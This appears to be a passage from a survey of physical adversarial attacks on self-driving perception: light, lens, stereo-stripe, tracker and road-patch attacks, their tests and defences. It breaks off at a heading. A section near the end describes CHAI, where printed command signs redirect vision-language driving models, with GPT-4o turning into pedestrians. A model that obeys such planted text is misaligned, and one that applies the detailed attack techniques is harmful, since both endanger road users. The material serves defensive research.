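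Rerunning an old attack often requires guesswork. RP2's results depend partly on where the stickers go, and *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) notes that the code for choosing those places is not public. The paper therefore uses the positions that Eykholt and colleagues published for stop signs. It also leaves out printing and photography, on the grounds that errors in a physical attack would only make the attack weaker.

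The studies also defined success differently. Eykholt and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier had correctly recognised the clean sign from the same place, and Lyu and colleagues used a similar rule for cars. Zhao and colleagues divided the successful frames by all frames, so their success rates for the hiding attack could include frames in which the detector would have missed the sign anyway. Their separate tests with a clean sign reduce this concern but don't correct the percentages.

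The code for AdvRoad, BEVCA and R-PGA is public, so other teams can recompute the patterns. Repeating the physical tests is harder, because the outcome depends on the printer, material, light and camera. Repeating the AdvRoad tests would also require the detector that Wang and colleagues trained for their own platform.

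## Experiments with light, lenses and stereo depth

Most of the printed patterns were computed to fool a particular neural network. An attacker can instead interfere with the camera while it takes the picture, so the network receives an image that is already wrong.

### Exposure and projected light

Each pixel on a camera sensor collects light for a set time, called the exposure, and the camera turns the total into a brightness value. If recent frames were too bright, the camera shortens the exposure, so a strong lamp aimed at the lens can darken the rest of the scene. If the camera cuts the exposure to a quarter, a pedestrian in dark clothes who had a brightness of 40 would drop to about 10 and might blend into the road. Light also reflects between the glass elements of the lens and leaves pale spots, called ghosts, elsewhere in the image.

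*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes an attack in which researchers projected patterns into a camera from a distance, creating false objects and altering real ones.

A fixed laser beam can also make object recognition less accurate, according to Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026). The paper describes a detector that runs on a small computer and looks for statistical and geometric traces of the beam. The detector was over 90% accurate but, like the uncertainty-based detectors of Maag and colleagues, could still raise frequent false alarms.

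Light can also change how an object looks. SLAP, a method from 2021, projects a computed pattern onto a stop sign so that a detector misses the sign. The pattern disappears when the projector is turned off, leaving no sticker to find. But a projector can only add light, so its pattern is fainter in daylight. If it adds 500 lux to a sign in a street lit at 100 lux, the sign receives six times as much light. In sunshine of 50,000 lux, the same projector adds only 1%. Researchers have also projected phantom pedestrians and signs in front of cars.

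Many camera sensors respond to infrared light, which people can't see. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used infrared light to attack traffic sign classification. Infrared gives the attacker less control over colour than a projector does. A filter that blocks infrared should remove most of the effect, but a camera that relies on infrared at night can't use the filter then.

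### Row-by-row readout and image stabilisers

Suppose a rolling-shutter camera starts exposing each row 20 microseconds after the row above, and a lamp near a sign repeatedly turns on for one millisecond and off for the next. The lamp is on for 50 rows and off for the next 50, so a sign 200 rows high gets two bright bands and two dark ones. People see a steady light because the lamp flickers 500 times a second.

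The stripes appear only if the exposure is short. If each row collected light for 10 milliseconds, every row would receive light from five flashes and the stripes would vanish.

In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used LEDs to mislead sign recognition in this way. The wrong reading is hard to keep stable. At 30 frames a second, the lamp in the example completes 16⅔ cycles per frame, so the stripes would shift by a third of a cycle each time, and the software might read the sign differently in each frame. To counter this, their system, GhostStripe, times the light to match the camera's operation and the car's movement.

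Guo and colleagues discuss countermeasures in the sensor, the recognition model and the driving system. For example, a sensor that exposes all rows at once would not record stripes.

Sound can disturb a camera that has an image stabiliser. The stabiliser measures shaking with a small motion sensor and shifts the lens or the image to cancel it. Sound at the sensor's resonant frequency makes its moving parts vibrate, so the stabiliser corrects for shaking that isn't happening and blurs the picture. Poltergeist, an attack from 2021, used this blur to make detectors miss objects, misclassify them or report false ones. The attack doesn't work on a camera without a stabiliser, and sound insulation around the motion sensor should weaken it.

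### Pulsed light against merged exposures

A road at night may contain both bright headlights and a pedestrian in a dark coat, and a single exposure rarely shows both well. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). Some commercial sensors use exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The shortest preserves detail in the headlights and the longest in the coat.

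Merging exposures works only if the light stays the same across all of them. Suppose a lamp gives a very short flash every 10 milliseconds. The longest exposure receives five flashes, the middle one at most one, and the shortest usually none. The longest exposure may then be so bright that the software discards it and uses the two shorter ones, in which the coat is almost black. A flashing lamp could therefore darken the merged picture even though it adds light.

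In *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026), Domeke, Kühr and colleagues used a 2-watt flashlight to test FLASH, an attack that flashes light at a camera. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera, but doesn't need to know how it merges exposures or match the flashes exactly to its timing. By contrast, rolling-shutter attacks require measurements of the particular camera, and projected patterns have to line up with an object.

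The researchers placed seven cameras in a dim room, two metres from the flashlight. They compared FLASH with a steady light of the same measured strength and with light flashing at random frequencies. The table shows how many frames were at least 80% darker under FLASH than in each comparison.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
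| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no merging) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

These percentages make the attack look stronger than it was. In one comparison, the Wyze camera's picture had a median brightness of 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH. The picture with no added light was 84% darker than the one under steady light, so it would also have met the 80% threshold. FLASH made the picture only slightly darker than it was with no added light.

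The camera's automatic lighting is better evidence that the timing of the flashes matters. In all ten FLASH trials, the Wyze camera turned on its own spotlight or infrared light, which it does when visibility is poor. It never did so in ten trials with steady light or ten with random flashing.

Domeke and colleagues accept that strong flashing light can also disturb cameras that do not merge exposures. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera did not merge exposures in these tests, yet 27% to 30% of its frames were at least 50% darker than in the comparisons.

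FLASH works best in the dark and at short range. In simulations with a 12-watt source, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. In simulated daylight, brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest settings. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a flashlight at the roadside would have little time to affect it.

Domeke and colleagues tested the driver-assistance software OpenPilot on a comma 3X camera device in a parked car, with the flashlight three metres in front of the camera. With an object ahead and no flashing, the display showed a red path, indicating that the way was blocked. Under FLASH, it showed neither the red path nor the green one that indicates a clear road. The researchers did not observe OpenPilot's internal state, so the missing path doesn't show that the software had failed to detect the object.

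In the recorded video, the attack affected a traffic cone and a pedestrian differently. In 23% of frames, the area around the cone was at least 50% darker than without the attack, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. But in the median frame, the cone was brighter than without the attack. The pedestrian was brighter in every frame and stood out more from the background, although glare and a dark band obscured part of the road.

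As a defence, Domeke and colleagues propose checking each exposure before merging and leaving out any with abnormal brightness. In 756 simulated night-time cases, their software found the disturbed exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The median error in the merged picture's brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

The test was fairly easy because the researchers disturbed only the longest of three exposures. On a road, a sudden but harmless change in lighting could also make the software reject an exposure. The unoptimised prototype added 109 milliseconds per picture, nearly as long as the Cityscapes camera takes to capture two frames. Sensors that record bright and dark detail at the same time should be less vulnerable because they don't have the gap between exposures that FLASH exploits.

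### Tape, scratches and added lenses

An attacker who can touch the car can alter the light's path without keeping a lamp nearby. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes one such attack, which researchers from Munich presented in August 2026 as *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. The attacker sticks a specific kind of tape over a camera or laser scanner. Laskov points out that both sensors are accessible from outside the car and that drivers rarely check them for tape.

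A film that bent all incoming light sideways by one degree would make an object 100 metres away seem to be 1.75 metres from its true position, about half the width of a lane. That could make a car on the verge appear to be in the lane, or the reverse. Inspecting the sensors before a journey would reveal the film. Software might also detect the shift if a fixed part of the car, such as the edge of the bonnet, appeared in the wrong place.

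An added lens can change an object's apparent distance because networks that estimate depth from a single camera rely partly on how large familiar objects look. A lens that magnifies the image by a quarter makes a car 20 metres away look as large as one at 16 metres, while a lens that shrinks the image by a fifth makes it look as large as one at 25 metres.

In *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024), researchers used a slider to change the apparent depth continuously. The attack also worked in a test that combined images from three cameras. It should affect any single-camera depth network, whatever its design. The researchers acknowledge that laser scanners, radar or ultrasonic sensors can defeat the attack by measuring distance directly.

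Lens scratches can also shift the estimated depth because they spread light into streaks. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports that these streaks changed the output of a single-camera depth network and a three-dimensional object detector, both in simulated images and with a real camera. The attack still worked on a commercial stereo camera when only one of its two lenses was scratched.

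The researchers tested three countermeasures, and none stopped the attack. Software that removes flare reduced the shift in depth but risked removing real parts of the scene. General image enhancement sometimes strengthened the effect. Adversarial training failed once the researchers designed a new scratch against the retrained network. They conclude that an effective defence probably has to inspect the lens, because checking the depth output is not enough.

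### Why repeating patterns confuse stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and calculates distance from the difference between their pictures. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly moves. The distance *Z* is

Z = f · B / d

where *B* is the space between the lenses, *f* is the focal length in pixels, and *d* is the offset between the object's positions in the two images. Take a camera with *B* = 12 cm and *f* = 1,000 pixels. An object with an offset of 12 pixels is 1,000 × 0.12 / 12 = 10 metres away.

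To find the offset, the software compares a small patch of the left image with patches along the same row of the right image and chooses the most similar one. This usually works on a number plate or a tail light, because nothing else in that row looks the same. But on evenly spaced stripes, many patches look almost identical. The table shows what happens if stripes on the object at 10 metres repeat every 4 pixels, or every 4 cm on its surface.

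| Match | Offset | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two stripes to one side | 4 pixels | 30 m |
| One stripe to that side | 8 pixels | 15 m |
| The correct stripe | 12 pixels | 10 m |
| One stripe to the other side | 16 pixels | 7.5 m |
| Two stripes to the other side | 20 pixels | 6 m |

If the software matches a stripe with one *k* places away, and the stripes are a distance *w* apart on the object, the calculated distance is

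Z_false = Z · B / (B + k·w)

with *k* negative for matches that make the object seem farther away. Matching the same wrong stripe therefore multiplies the true distance by the same factor throughout the car's approach. With *k* = −2, an obstacle seems three times as far away as it is.

*DoubleStar* (2021) describes attacks that use two lamps to make a stereo camera system detect a false obstacle. The software matches the glare from one lamp in the left image with the glare from the other lamp in the right image, then calculates a distance to the false obstacle that depends on the spacing of the lamps. With the camera in the example, two lamps 10 metres away and 12 cm apart could produce a false obstacle at 5 metres.

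### Shifting an obstacle by up to 20 metres

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed that simple repeating patterns, which do not have to be computed with a neural network, can control the distance that a stereo camera measures to a real obstacle. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

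Researchers trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras divide the scene into pixels and to their calibration. Dividing the scene into pixels can make a wrong match fit better than the correct one. In a simplified example, the correct offset between the left and right images is 12.4 pixels, which corresponds to 9.7 metres, but the software tries only whole offsets from 1 to 24. At an offset of 12, the stripes are misaligned by 0.4 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4.3 pixels, matching each one to the stripe two places over gives an offset of 12.4 + 8.6 = 21. The stripes then align exactly, so the software chooses this match and calculates a distance of 5.7 metres.

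If the stripes repeat every 4.4 pixels instead, matching one stripe over in the other direction gives 12.4 − 4.4 = 8 pixels, and the calculated distance is 15 metres. In this example, changing the stripes' spacing by about a millimetre determines whether the obstacle seems too close or too far away. The best match would also change as the car moved, so a fixed pattern might not produce the same false distance for long.

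Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with laser-scanner data, and a second commercial camera, the Intel RealSense D435. They found a similar vulnerability in the neural networks. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough to trick such systems.

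In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system behind it placed part of the vehicle closer than it was. A half-second attack, eight or nine frames at 17 frames a second, was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The researchers also showed in the CARLA simulator that the attack is feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h.

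This braking is a false positive for the whole system, although the vehicle in front was real. Making an obstacle seem farther away could be more dangerous. If it seems 20 metres farther away than it is, a car travelling at 40 km/h might brake 1.8 seconds too late, because it covers 20 metres in that time. However, the 20-metre shift is a maximum measured on the camera, and the braking test involved an obstacle that seemed too close.

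Earlier work suggests that how the pattern repeats matters. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeating a computed texture without gaps worked in digital tests but poorly in print. Adding regular gaps turned the texture into stripes and made the attack much more effective. The printed patch also misled an Intel RealSense camera. This fits the success of simple stripes in the newer experiments.

Such attacks can work even in low light. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes PatchHunter, a method that searches for effective patterns without adjusting individual pixels. The researchers tested it on stored driving images, in CARLA and on a vehicle with industrial stereo cameras. In difficult conditions such as low light, it produced wrong depth matches for over 40% of the scored pixels, while patches optimised pixel by pixel had almost no effect.

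Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same errors without an attacker, according to the University of Florida. A metal grille can also seem much closer than it is and make a robot stop for an obstacle that isn't there.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not work against their attack. Their own defence finds and suppresses false depths using similarity scores, which measure how well patches from the two images match. On an ordinary surface, the best match might score 0.95 and the next best 0.40. On stripes, several matches might score between 0.93 and 0.95, which would indicate that the best one may be wrong.

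For conventional matching algorithms, the defence detects repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing a wrong distance. For neural networks, the researchers changed the models themselves instead of just training them on more striped images. They tested the defences in simulation and with a real vehicle at a closed test site. A simpler defence that discarded every uncertain match would leave the car without a measured distance for a striped roadworks barrier.

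## Simulations and closed-loop tests of whole driving systems

Most of the experiments described so far scored a network on recorded images. If the network misses a stop sign in one recorded frame, the next frame doesn't change. In a moving car, the network's output affects steering and braking, which determine where the camera takes its next picture. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, either in a simulator or with a real vehicle.

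The feedback can work for or against the attacker. If an error in lane detection makes a car drift 20 cm to the left, the software may notice the drift in the following frames and steer back. But a pattern on the road may have a stronger effect the further left the car goes, so each error leads to a larger one. A car that slows down after a brief glimpse of a sign also spends longer approaching it and gets more chances to detect it.

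### How a track starts and ends

Tracking software filters out many brief detection errors before they can affect the brakes. As Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, the software starts a track only after the detector has found an object in *H* consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after the detector has missed the object in *R* consecutive frames. For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, they cite a recommendation of *H* = 6 (0.2 seconds) and *R* = 60 (2 seconds).

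Some systems use much lower thresholds. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the thresholds for two open-source driving systems as 4 and 6 for Baidu's Apollo and 3 and 5 for Autoware. The table shows the effect of the same errors under each pair of thresholds.

| Detector's error | H = 6, R = 60 | H = 4, R = 6 | H = 3, R = 5 |
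|---|---|---|---|
| False sign in 1 frame | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| False sign in 3 consecutive frames | Ignored | Ignored | False track |
| False sign in 5 consecutive frames | Ignored | False track | False track |
| Tracked sign missed in 1 frame | Track survives | Track survives | Track survives |
| Tracked sign missed in 5 consecutive frames | Track survives | Track survives | Track deleted |
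| Tracked sign missed in 6 consecutive frames | Track survives | Track deleted | Track deleted |

The timing of an attack can matter more than its success rate. Suppose an attack hides a sign in every second frame, a success rate of 50%. If the software is already tracking the sign, the track survives under all three settings, because each detection resets the count of misses. If the attack begins before a track exists, the detector never finds the sign in enough consecutive frames to start one.

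The thresholds also prolong any error they fail to filter out. With *R* = 60, a false sign that has gained a track stays in the system for two seconds after the detector stops detecting it, and a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. A real sign that has lost its track returns after six detections, during which the car travels less than 3 metres.

According to Jia and colleagues, an attack that only hides an object needs a success rate above 98% to delete a track when *R* = 60, because one detection in 60 frames is enough to keep the track. If misses were independent, an attack with a 98% success rate would hide the object throughout a given stretch of 60 frames only 30% of the time. An attack with a 90% success rate would do so 0.2% of the time. With *R* = 6, the 90% attack would hide the object for all six frames of a given stretch 53% of the time.

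### Stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs for five combinations of attack (RP2, SIB or FTE) and detector, and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4. The signs stood at the roadside and the camera moved along the lane, whereas in earlier tests the car had often driven straight at the sign. They then measured how often the detector found each sign at each distance.

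They applied these rates in a driving simulator called SVL. If a detector had missed a printed sign in 60% of the frames at some distance, the simulation randomly discarded 60% of the sign's detections at that distance. The simulated car used a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's planner and OpenPilot's speed controller.

None of the five attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although four of them had hidden the sign in 41% to 71% of frames. The fifth, SIB against Faster R-CNN, had hidden it in only 5%. Most of the misses occurred too far from the sign to affect whether the car stopped. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, so the car was tracking the sign before it had to brake.

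The highest frame-level score, 71.2% for RP2 against YOLO v2, is especially misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector couldn't find even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. The detector's average miss rate for the clean sign over the same ranges was 66.4%, so the stickers added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

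The signs may not have matched the original attacks exactly. Wang and colleagues could not get the source code, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE and used sign images supplied by SIB's developers. Their version of RP2 scored 61.0% in the original test setup, close to the published 63.5%. They suspect that SIB did badly against Faster R-CNN because their copy of the detector differed from the one SIB was designed to fool.

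The lack of violations also depended on the setup. With Apollo's tracking thresholds and gentle braking, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 made the car run the stop sign in 20% of trials at 35 mph. With Autoware's thresholds, this rose to 50%. In a separate test, an existing T-shirt pattern designed to hide its wearer from detectors led the car to hit a pedestrian wearing it in about 47% of trials, averaged over three detectors and three speeds.

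### Choosing the frames that matter

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car decides whether to stop. Their method, SysAdv, changes how expectation over transformation chooses its simulated views. Earlier attacks had sampled every sign size in the image equally often, but a car approaching at constant speed records far more frames in which the sign is small. A sign of real size *L* at distance *D* appears with size *s* = *fL*/*D*, where *f* is the camera's focal length. If the car starts at distance *D₀*, travels at speed *v* and takes η frames a second, then by the time the sign reaches size *s* the camera has taken

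F = (D₀ − fL/s) · η/v

frames. The number of frames per unit of size is the derivative of this:

dF/ds = ηfL / (v · s²)

As a car approaches a sign, its camera records four times as many frames in which the sign is about 30 pixels high as frames in which it is about 60. SysAdv samples sign sizes in these proportions.

It also ignores distances that can't affect the outcome. Hiding the sign makes no difference when the car is too close to stop in time, or so far away that the detector would miss even a clean sign. A narrower range also makes the pattern easier to optimise. In a separate simulation, an RP2 pattern computed for signs of 30 to 100 pixels succeeded in 70.5% of frames, compared with 51.9% for one computed for 30 to 416 pixels.

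The table compares the original attacks with the redesigned ones. It leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes failed to stop for a clean sign.

| Attack and detector | Frames hidden at critical distances | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 33.1% → 84.6% | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 33.8% → 65.6% | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | as above | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
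| FTE, YOLO v5 | 26.6% → 57.4% | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | as above | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | as above | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Slower cars were harder to fool because they could brake later, when the sign looked larger. Against YOLO v5 at 25 mph, the redesigned attack worked only after the researchers added a penalty that made the pattern smoother, and even then the car ran the sign in only one of ten trials.

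Each percentage comes from only ten runs. The jump from 0% to 100% is far too large to be chance, but the 0% results don't show that the original attacks are harmless. If the true violation rate were 20%, ten runs would still produce no violations about one time in nine.

### Hijacking a track

An attacker can also exploit the tracker instead of outlasting it. In the attack by Jia and colleagues, a patch on a car makes the detector replace the car's real box with a similar one slightly to one side. The false box is close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track. The tracker then estimates that the car is moving sideways and uses that motion to predict its next position.

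Suppose the real box is 100 pixels wide and stays in the same place, and the tracker accepts any match with an IoU of at least 0.3. A false box shifted sideways by 30 pixels has an IoU of 70/130 = 0.54 with the prediction, so the tracker accepts it. If the tracker relies entirely on the detection, it now estimates a sideways speed of 30 pixels per frame and predicts a shift of 60 pixels in the next frame. The real box then reappears in its original place, but its IoU with the prediction is only 40/160 = 0.25, so the tracker rejects it. The attack needs more false frames against a tracker that gives more weight to its own predictions.

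The stray track then persists for up to *R* frames, and the real car has no track until the detector finds it in *H* frames. A patch on a parked car can therefore create a phantom that seems to pull out in front of the victim, and a patch on the car ahead can make that car seem to leave the lane. With the recommended thresholds, the phantom can last for two seconds after the attack ends, while the car ahead is missing for only 0.2 seconds. The phantom seems more likely to affect driving, unless the attacker can repeat the attack on the car ahead.

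Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 street videos, ten for each kind of attack, with YOLO v3 as the detector. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average and succeeded almost every time with three. An attack that only hid the car succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted for all *R* frames. Moving a parked car into the lane usually took fewer frames than moving a car out of it, because the false motion differed more from the parked car's existing track.

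These were recorded clips, so no car braked or swerved in response, and the researchers did not print the patches. An attack counted as a success if the tracker could no longer match the real car to any existing track once the attack had stopped. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists three later attacks on trackers of this kind and classes one of them, ControlLoc (2024), as a black-box physical attack.

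### A road patch that bends the lane

Lane keeping shows most clearly why closed-loop testing matters, because a single wrong frame has almost no effect. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied OpenPilot's lane-keeping software, which limits how quickly the steering can turn. At 45 mph, an extreme steering command based on one attacked frame could move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame, whereas the car has to move 73.5 centimetres to leave a highway lane.

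The attack therefore has to work on many frames in a row while the car's movement keeps changing the view. Sato and colleagues approximated this loop from an ordinary recorded drive. For each frame, their program converts the picture to an overhead view, adds a patch to the road and runs the lane-keeping software on the result. It then uses a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where the steering would take the car, shifts and rotates the next overhead picture to match, and converts that picture back to the camera's view.

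The software calculates steering in a way that gives the attacker no usable gradient. Sato and colleagues instead maximised the slope of the path that the software intends to follow:

sum over frames t, sum over path points d, of ρₜ′(d)

Here ρₜ is the intended path in frame *t*, and ρₜ′(*d*) is its slope at point *d*. Raising the slope bends the path to one side. The patch looks like a dirty road repair. It contains only shades of grey, keeps the original lane lines and has no marks brighter than those lines.

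The researchers tested attacks to the left and to the right on each of 40 recorded drives, for 80 cases in total. An attack counted as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for a driver's reaction time. Patches 24 to 36 metres long succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases, after about 0.9 seconds on average. Sato and colleagues also compared their method with two simpler ones that ignored how the car's movement affects later frames.

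| Patch length | Dirty road patch | Pattern optimised for a single frame | Painted white lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The single-frame pattern was also optimized with expectation over transformation, to account for different positions and angles. It still did much worse, probably because random views don't match the sequence of views that the car's camera records as the car drifts.

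In closed-loop simulations with a 70-metre patch, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time, from all 18 starting positions. To test printing and lighting, the researchers also built a 1:12 scale road and filmed it with OpenPilot's own camera device. The printed patch produced a steering command of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4 degrees. Without the patch, the command was 0.9 degrees to the right.

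Sato and colleagues then drove a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. The researchers fed the false lane positions from the simulation directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road, so the test shows what happens after lane detection fails, but not whether a full-size patch would make it fail.

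The Camry's other safety features did not prevent any of the collisions. The lane departure warning did not trigger because it used the same false lane positions. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The researchers never saw the automatic emergency braking engage, possibly because Toyota's system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely.

### Cross-checks between sensors and over time

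A commonly proposed defense against camera attacks is to check the cameras against radar and laser scanners (lidar). An adversarial pattern doesn't change the shape that lidar measures, so a pedestrian wearing one on a T-shirt should still appear as an obstacle. Lidar is less helpful for reading painted information. It can measure the plate of a stop sign but may not distinguish the word "stop" from a speed limit. It can sometimes detect lane lines, because they reflect laser light differently from asphalt. Sato and colleagues note that the consumer cars they considered generally had no lidar, mainly because of its cost. They thought a detailed lane map would be a more practical check, although errors in the car's estimated position could cause false alarms.

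When a car's sensors disagree, it needs a rule for deciding whether an object is there. Suppose an attack makes the camera miss a pedestrian in 90% of frames, and the lidar independently misses the pedestrian in 5%. If the car reacts when either sensor detects the pedestrian, it misses the pedestrian in 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of frames. If it reacts only when both do, it misses the pedestrian in 90.5% of frames. However, the first rule also makes the car react to a false pedestrian that only the camera detects, while the second prevents this. Combining sensors therefore still involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms.

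Khan and colleagues describe two main ways of combining sensors. In early fusion, a network receives combined low-level data from all the sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches the detectors' boxes. For example, it may project the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and accept the match if the overlap exceeds a threshold.

Late fusion can fail even when the camera is working correctly, because a box in an image doesn't determine an object's distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide at 40 metres covers 45 pixels. A false group of lidar points 0.9 metres wide at 20 metres covers the same 45 pixels, so the two boxes match. Khan and colleagues cite "frustum attacks" by Hallyburton and colleagues, which keep the false lidar data consistent with the camera image. A frustum is the widening region of space behind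 a box in the image.

Khan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which specially made objects disturbed camera, lidar and radar together and got past the redundancy checks. In their own digital simulation, Khan and colleagues combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar signals, which made the system detect phantom objects with high confidence. The simulation shows that a fusion system can accept coordinated false data, but not how easily someone could produce such data on a road. Only a small number of the studies in their review examined fusion, so there is little evidence for or against it as a defense.

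A car can also check whether what it detects is physically possible. In the hijacked-track example, the other car appeared to move sideways by 30 pixels per frame. If it was 20 metres away, that is 0.6 metres per frame, or 65 km/h at 30 frames a second. No car slides sideways that fast, so a limit on sideways speed would reject the false box. An attacker could shift the box more slowly to stay under the limit, but would then have to fool the detector in more frames.

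Such limits can't be very strict. A rule that rejects any pedestrian who first appears ten metres ahead would stop many phantoms, but it would also reject a child who runs out from behind a parked van. A check is also no use if it depends on the same wrong data as the system it checks, as the Camry's silent lane departure warning shows.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to decide what the car should do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked one such system, DriveLM, with signs that people can read. DriveLM asks the model a series of questions about six camera images and then asks for an action, such as braking or turning left.

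This black-box attack uses a second language model to propose short commands, learn which ones worked and build up a list. An optimiser then searches for the combination of command, lettering colour and background colour that works best across several images. Colour can decide whether the attack succeeds; in one scene with pedestrians crossing, a sign reading "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and succeeded in another.

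With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the system chose the attacker's action in 81.8% of tests. Burbano and colleagues inserted the signs digitally into stored street photographs, so this was neither a road test nor a closed-loop test. The signs worked equally well on photographs the optimiser had not used, where the rate was 81.9% with a sign and 2.1% without one. On the same photographs, the open model InternVL chose the attacker's action 51.3% of the time with the sign and 33.1% without it, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

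Perception still worked in these tests. In one example, GPT-4o identified the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals, but chose to turn left into the people crossing because it treated the sign as an instruction. A better detector or an added lidar would not prevent this attack, because it changes the decision rather than removing the pedestrian from the information that the planner receives, as a hiding attack does.

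The researchers also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car with another robot in its path. GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other robot and 92.5% when it was beside the route, compared with 4.3% without a sign. One answer included the risk of a collision but then gave the sign as a reason that going ahead was safe. The comparison didn't include a sign with harmless text, so it doesn't show how much of the effect depended on the particular command.

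The closed-loop test used a drone, not a car. In a flight simulator, a drone looking for a safe landing place always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. After the researchers put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the debris-covered roof, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

A car has to obey real signs, including temporary ones held by road workers, so it cannot stop these attacks by ignoring all text. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system should judge whether an instruction fits the situation. For example, a separate rule could forbid the car from moving towards any pedestrian it has detected, whatever the language model decides. They did not test such a defence, or a model trained specifically for driving.

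### What simulators leave out

Wang and colleagues replaced the simulator's camera with detection rates measured on real signs. This avoids unrealistic computer graphics, but they decided independently for each frame whether to discard a detection. Real misses tend to come in runs, because neighbouring frames look alike. If misses are independent and occur in 60% of frames, the chance of missing a sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. It could be several times higher if the same misses came in long runs. The simulation may therefore have made the original attacks look weaker than they are. The detection rates were also measured with an iPhone on sunny days, not with a car's own camera in rain or at night.

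Attacks may also rank differently in reality than in simulation, as the camouflage tests on a model car showed. Sato and colleagues' simulation did not include emergency braking or collision warnings, so they had to use a real car to find out whether these would help. The stereo-camera attack that triggered emergency braking used a pattern projected onto a real vehicle, so it tested the camera's capture of the light, a step the Camry experiment skipped.

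Closed-loop studies also depend on software that researchers can inspect. Sato and colleagues chose OpenPilot partly because it was the only production lane-keeping system with public code, and they could not test their patch on Tesla's or General Motors' systems. Wang and colleagues' simulated car kept no record of a sign once its track was deleted, whereas some production cars store a detected sign for much longer.

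## Tests on production cars and reports from public roads

Outsiders can't inspect the software in a production car, so an attacker usually has to compute a pattern on another network and hope it also works on the car. Researchers have seldom tested whether it does. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) list six earlier studies that used printed patterns to hide road signs or make systems see false ones. Four of the studies didn't test a production car, and the other two tested one car model each. Wang and colleagues, several of whom had also run the simulated stop-sign tests, then tested three of the published attacks on four cars.

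### Three hiding attacks on four cars

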